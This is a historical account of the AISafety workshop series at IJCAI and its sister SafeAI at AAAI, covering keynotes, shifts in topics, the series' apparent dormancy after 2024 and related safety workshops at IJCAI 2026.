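The researchers also tried to improve the detectors, some of which replace words in a text and measure how far its likelihood falls. Replacing more words and repeating the process more often raised the score of one such detector, FastDetectGPT, from 0.640 to about 0.82, but the gains stopped after about ten repetitions. Taguchi and colleagues considered a score in the high 0.9s necessary for practical use. RADAR, a detector trained on examples, scored 0.939 on the same task.

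These scores are out of date, since GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 are far behind the models of 2026. The difficulty does not depend on the model, because a detector that relies on likelihood still has to work without the prompt. Other researchers soon studied the influence of prompts too. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection* (2024) cites the work of Taguchi and colleagues two months before they were due to present it in Jeju.

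### The guests

Both keynote speakers in 2024 were concerned with getting AI approved for use. Konstantin Dmitriev described how aviation rules for machine learning had developed, and followed one certification case from beginning to end. In 2021, Christophe Gabreau and colleagues had described aviation standards that were still being drafted.

Loïc Cantat presented the findings of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry. SafeAI held a special session for the programme in 2022 and called it Europe's largest initiative for a software platform for engineering such systems. François Terrier of CEA LIST co-chaired that session. Several of AISafety's organisers came from the same institute, so they probably chose Cantat partly through their own contacts. Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School was also a guest at SafeAI that year, speaking on AI that assists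 decisions in warfare.

Yonah Welker gave the third guest talk in Jeju, on policy and "ability-centered" AI. None of the three titles mentions AGI or loss of control. The talks suit engineers with a product to certify, and the 2024 programme committee included many such people.

### How far the emphasis moved

Reinforcement learning does not appear in the titles of the four sessions, eight papers or guest talks in the 2024 programme, and the organisers had not asked for it in the call. Yet Pedroza and colleagues write in their preface to the 2024 papers that a "particular focus on Reinforcement Learning techniques" had enriched that year's workshop. The sentence would have suited 2023, when AISafety shared its programme with Safe RL, and it may be left over from that year. Even in the 2023 volume, only two of the nine papers are recognisably about reinforcement learning from their titles.

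The decline of long-term questions is easier to see. The 2020 volume had the paper on CDT and one by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan on how a system can misread what people want if it is wrong about the options they had. In 2021, four of the 18 papers dealt with the limits of AI or much more capable systems, including one on using chess to study AI "oracles" that only give advice. Yampolskiy was an author of all four. The 2023 edition still had a session with value alignment in its name, but its only published paper was about open-source AI and alignment with the European Union's AI Act.

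The emphasis changed less than the difference between the volumes suggests. Most of the work was already engineering in 2020, and so few people wrote the long-term papers that the number could have dropped because two or three of them sent their work elsewhere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's departure from the committee in early 2022 fits the timing, though no evidence connects the two. The volumes are also incomplete records of the meetings.

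By 2024 the engineers had moved on to applying established methods to language models and transformers, and they had a certification case to discuss, whereas in 2021 they had draft standards. The organisers kept inviting work on AGI and corrigibility, but the published programmes after 2021 show little sign that the people who do that work were still coming.

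## Whether the series continues

AISafety has not met since August 2024. It is missing from IJCAI's workshop lists for 2025 and 2026, and its organisers are not known to have announced that they had ended it, paused it or moved it to another conference. As of December 2026, the series looks dormant and has probably ended.

### What would count as continuing

A later workshop would continue the AISafety series if it kept the name and at least some of the organisers, or if its organisers said it did. Several workshops at IJCAI 2026 dealt with AI safety, but a similar subject is not enough to make one of them part of the series.

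The organisers of AIofAI, a workshop on the harmful effects of AI, mention three earlier editions at IJCAI in their call, although they planned the 2026 edition for the Web Conference in Dubai. When AISafety merged with Safe RL in 2023, the Safe RL organisers explained the change to their authors and called AISafety "a good IJCAI tradition since 2019". Both committees stayed, so the joint meeting was still an edition of AISafety under a longer title.

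A shared organiser is weak evidence that a later workshop continues AISafety, unless the workshop also shares the name or is stated to be a continuation. IJCAI's schedule for Montreal in 2025 lists a Han Yu among the organisers of a workshop on federated learning (training one model on data that stays with its various owners). This is presumably the Nanyang researcher who helped to run the first AISafety, but the workshop belongs to a different series.

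### The IJCAI lists for 2025 and 2026

IJCAI scheduled its 2025 conference for Montreal from 16 to 22 August, with a satellite event in Guangzhou from 29 to 31 August for authors who might have trouble getting a Canadian visa. AISafety is not among the 28 workshops on the Montreal schedule, and none of its organisers from 2020 to 2024 ran any of them.

AISafety is also missing from a second IJCAI list, which has 34 workshops. Seven of these had no slot in Montreal and may have been the ones for Guangzhou, though this is only an inference from comparing the lists. They cover subjects such as language models in finance, reading tiny facial expressions and compressing large models. The two lists together have 35 different workshops, none with "safe" or "safety" in its title.

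For Bremen in August 2026, IJCAI lists 40 workshops, including one cancelled, and again AISafety is absent.

AISafety last appeared on IJCAI's workshop list in 2024. Other workshops on that list help show how much its later absence means. Those on fair division, spatio-temporal reasoning and AI for ageing appeared again in both 2025 and 2026, so established series can keep their place. Two others were missing in 2025 but returned in 2026. One of them, on data science and optimisation, was in its sixth edition in 2024 and its eighth in 2026, which suggests that its organisers held the seventh elsewhere.

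One missing year is weak evidence that a series has ended. The evidence is stronger here because the workshop missed two years in a row after meeting with every IJCAI conference since 2019. The workshop lists don't show whether the organisers submitted a proposal for either year. If they did, the small meeting in Jeju may have counted against them.

### Looking for a statement

The most recent evidence of the series is *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2024 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety 2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which CEUR-WS published in December 2024. In their preface, the editors still refer to a series of workshops and link to its website, but they don't say whether there will be another edition. This is weak evidence that the series has ended, because they submitted the volume in October 2024, probably before IJCAI had chosen its workshops for the following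 summer.

There is no known call for papers for a 2025 or 2026 edition of AISafety. The 2024 call referred authors to the same website for up-to-date information, so any announcement about the workshop's future would most likely have appeared there, but the site's current content is unconfirmed.

In November 2025, dblp's index of the whole series, *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*, still ended with the 2023 edition, although the 2024 papers had been online for almost a year. A 2025 edition could therefore have taken place without being listed there.

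AISafety is not in the AAAI conference's programmes for 2025 or 2026, though AAAI would have been the most natural place for it to move, since its organisers had run SafeAI there. The workshop on AI governance that met on the same day as AISafety in Jeju does seem to have moved to AAAI, whose programmes for both years include a workshop with nearly the same title.

### SafeAI after 2023

SafeAI had stopped even earlier. Its fifth edition, in Washington on 13 and 14 February 2023, is the last on record.

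SafeAI is not on the workshop lists for any of the three AAAI conferences since then. Akinli-Kocak, Bianco and colleagues list all 35 workshops held in Vancouver in February 2024. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference*, by Alon, Annunziata and colleagues, lists the 49 held in Philadelphia, and AIhub, a news site about AI research, lists the 52 planned for Singapore in January 2026. The Philadelphia list includes a workshop on datasets and evaluators of AI safety, but its only apparent connection to SafeAI is the similar subject.

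In January 2026, SafeAI's website, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still showed the invitation to the 2023 meeting, with a note that the speakers would be announced.

The organizers' workload is a more plausible reason for the end of SafeAI than a lack of papers. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*, report 48 submissions, more than in 2019 or 2021. The committee accepted 17 full papers and 11 posters, enough for nine sessions over two days. Largely the same people had been running both SafeAI and AISafety, and after February 2023 they kept only AISafety. They do not seem to have explained the decision publicly.

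The last SafeAI also had more on long-term questions than AISafety did by then. Stuart Russell and Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley and Song-Chun Zhu of Peking University held a panel on AGI and alignment, and Vincent Conitzer spoke about the foundations of cooperative AI. Rachel Freedman co-wrote a paper on learning what people want from several human teachers. Conitzer and Freedman had both had work in AISafety's 2020 volume, so at least some of the people missing from its later programmes were still coming to its sister workshop. The organisers lost that meeting place too when SafeAI stopped.

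A workshop at another conference has since used the name SafeAI. SafeAI (2026), the second workshop on safe AI at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), is scheduled for 21 August 2026 in Amsterdam. Its topics include reward hacking, human oversight and safety-critical systems, so a reader could easily mistake it for the old SafeAI at AAAI. However, none of its five chairs organised the AAAI workshop, and its numbering does not include the five workshops held there.

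SafeAI could still return to AAAI. The next AAAI workshops are on 22 and 23 February 2027, and AAAI was scheduled to notify organisers of its decisions on their proposals on 25 September 2026. It is unconfirmed whether SafeAI was accepted.

### The safety workshops at Bremen

Although AISafety was absent, IJCAI 2026 had more on safety than the year before. Five of its workshops covered parts of AISafety's old subject.

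| Workshop | August 2026 | Main subject | Known organisers or contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 16 | AI agents | Maybury, Wahlster, Liu, Rossi, Christodorescu |
| RobustifAI | 15 | Generative AI | Cheng (contact) |
| AIGC Safety | 15, half a day | AI-generated content | Unconfirmed for 2026; Li, Miao and ten others ran the 2025 workshop it follows |
| TRUST-AI | 15–16 | Trustworthy AI in general | Unconfirmed |
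| Safe Physical AI | 15–16 | Robots and other machines that act in the physical world | Alt, Hochgeschwender, Paaßen, Ramirez Amaro, Robey, Wood |

The SAFER (Safe Agentic AI Framework and Ecosystem Roadmapping) workshop aimed to draw up a roadmap for making agentic AI trustworthy. Agentic AI systems plan and act on behalf of people or organisations. The roadmap resembles the AI Safety Landscape, AISafety's attempt to map the field, but SAFER covered only agentic AI.

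The names in the table come from IJCAI's *Outreach*, which lists them as the committee for a public panel connected with the workshop. Mark Maybury chaired the committee and moderated the panel on the evening of 16 August. The speakers discussed trust, open-source approaches to safety and how governance could keep pace with AI agents, according to *IJCAI 2026* (2026), a daily report by the German Informatics Society (GI).

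Francesca Rossi of IBM, a member of that committee, is the only known organiser of the five workshops with a link to AISafety. She served on AISafety's programme committee in 2024 and reviewed for SafeAI in 2023, but her involvement alone does not make SAFER a successor to AISafety.

RobustifAI came closest to the engineering papers that had filled most of AISafety's programmes. Its organisers asked what failures a generative system should be able to detect, tolerate or prevent when its inputs change, when someone attacks it or when it uses other software tools. They also asked how to build monitoring and assurance into every stage of a system's life, and how to test robustness beyond narrow benchmarks. The contact person, Chih-Hong Cheng of the University of Oldenburg, never organised AISafety.

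Safe Physical AI had the widest mix of disciplines. According to IJCAI's page, this first edition invites work from robotics, control, ethics, law and philosophy. The topics range from the familiar problem of checking a robot while it operates to monitoring AI models that their users have reason not to trust. Its programme committee included roboticists, lawyers and Justin Shenk of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. AISafety had tried to bring together much the same groups, but it was not limited to physical systems.

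The organisers of Safe Physical AI also wanted plenty of discussion, but they assigned no discussants to criticise the four-page papers. Each of these papers got seven minutes for a talk and seven for questions. Presenters of one-page abstracts spoke for two minutes and then stood by their posters. They could also request a mentor, who would be an invited speaker or other senior researcher, to comment on a draft of the poster and visit it during the session. The timetable had room for 16 short papers and at least 20 posters, compared with eight papers in Jeju. Authors could submit work already published elsewhere, which makes it easier to fill a programme.

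TRUST-AI, the second European workshop on trustworthy AI, was the broadest of the five and received 45 submissions by its May deadline, about four times as many as AISafety had in 2024. The two are not fully comparable because TRUST-AI published short papers and met in Europe, where many of the likely authors work. Even so, the count suggests that a general workshop on neighbouring subjects could still attract plenty of papers at IJCAI. TRUST-AI also planned to publish its papers with CEUR-WS, as AISafety had done.

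AIGC Safety is the easiest of the five to confuse with AISafety. Its web address contains "ai-safety-workshop", and anyone searching for a 2026 edition of AISafety may well land on it. Its full title is *The 2nd Workshop on AIGC Safety from Dual Perspectives of Model and Content*, where AIGC means AI-generated content. On the workshop's own page, IJCAI's *DDL 2.0*, the organisers call it a follow-up to their 2025 workshop on detecting deepfakes, which are fake images, video or sound made with AI. None of the twelve people who ran that workshop had organised AISafety.

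The subject is also narrower. The organisers describe defending against harmful content by stopping a model from producing it and by recognising it once it is circulating. The workshop also included a competition, and prizewinners had to submit a paper to receive their certificates.

Four of the five workshops met on 15 August, and three on the 16th. Someone at Safe Physical AI would have had to leave to hear about generative models at RobustifAI, whereas in Jeju the papers on autonomous vehicles and on machine-written text were in the same one-day programme.
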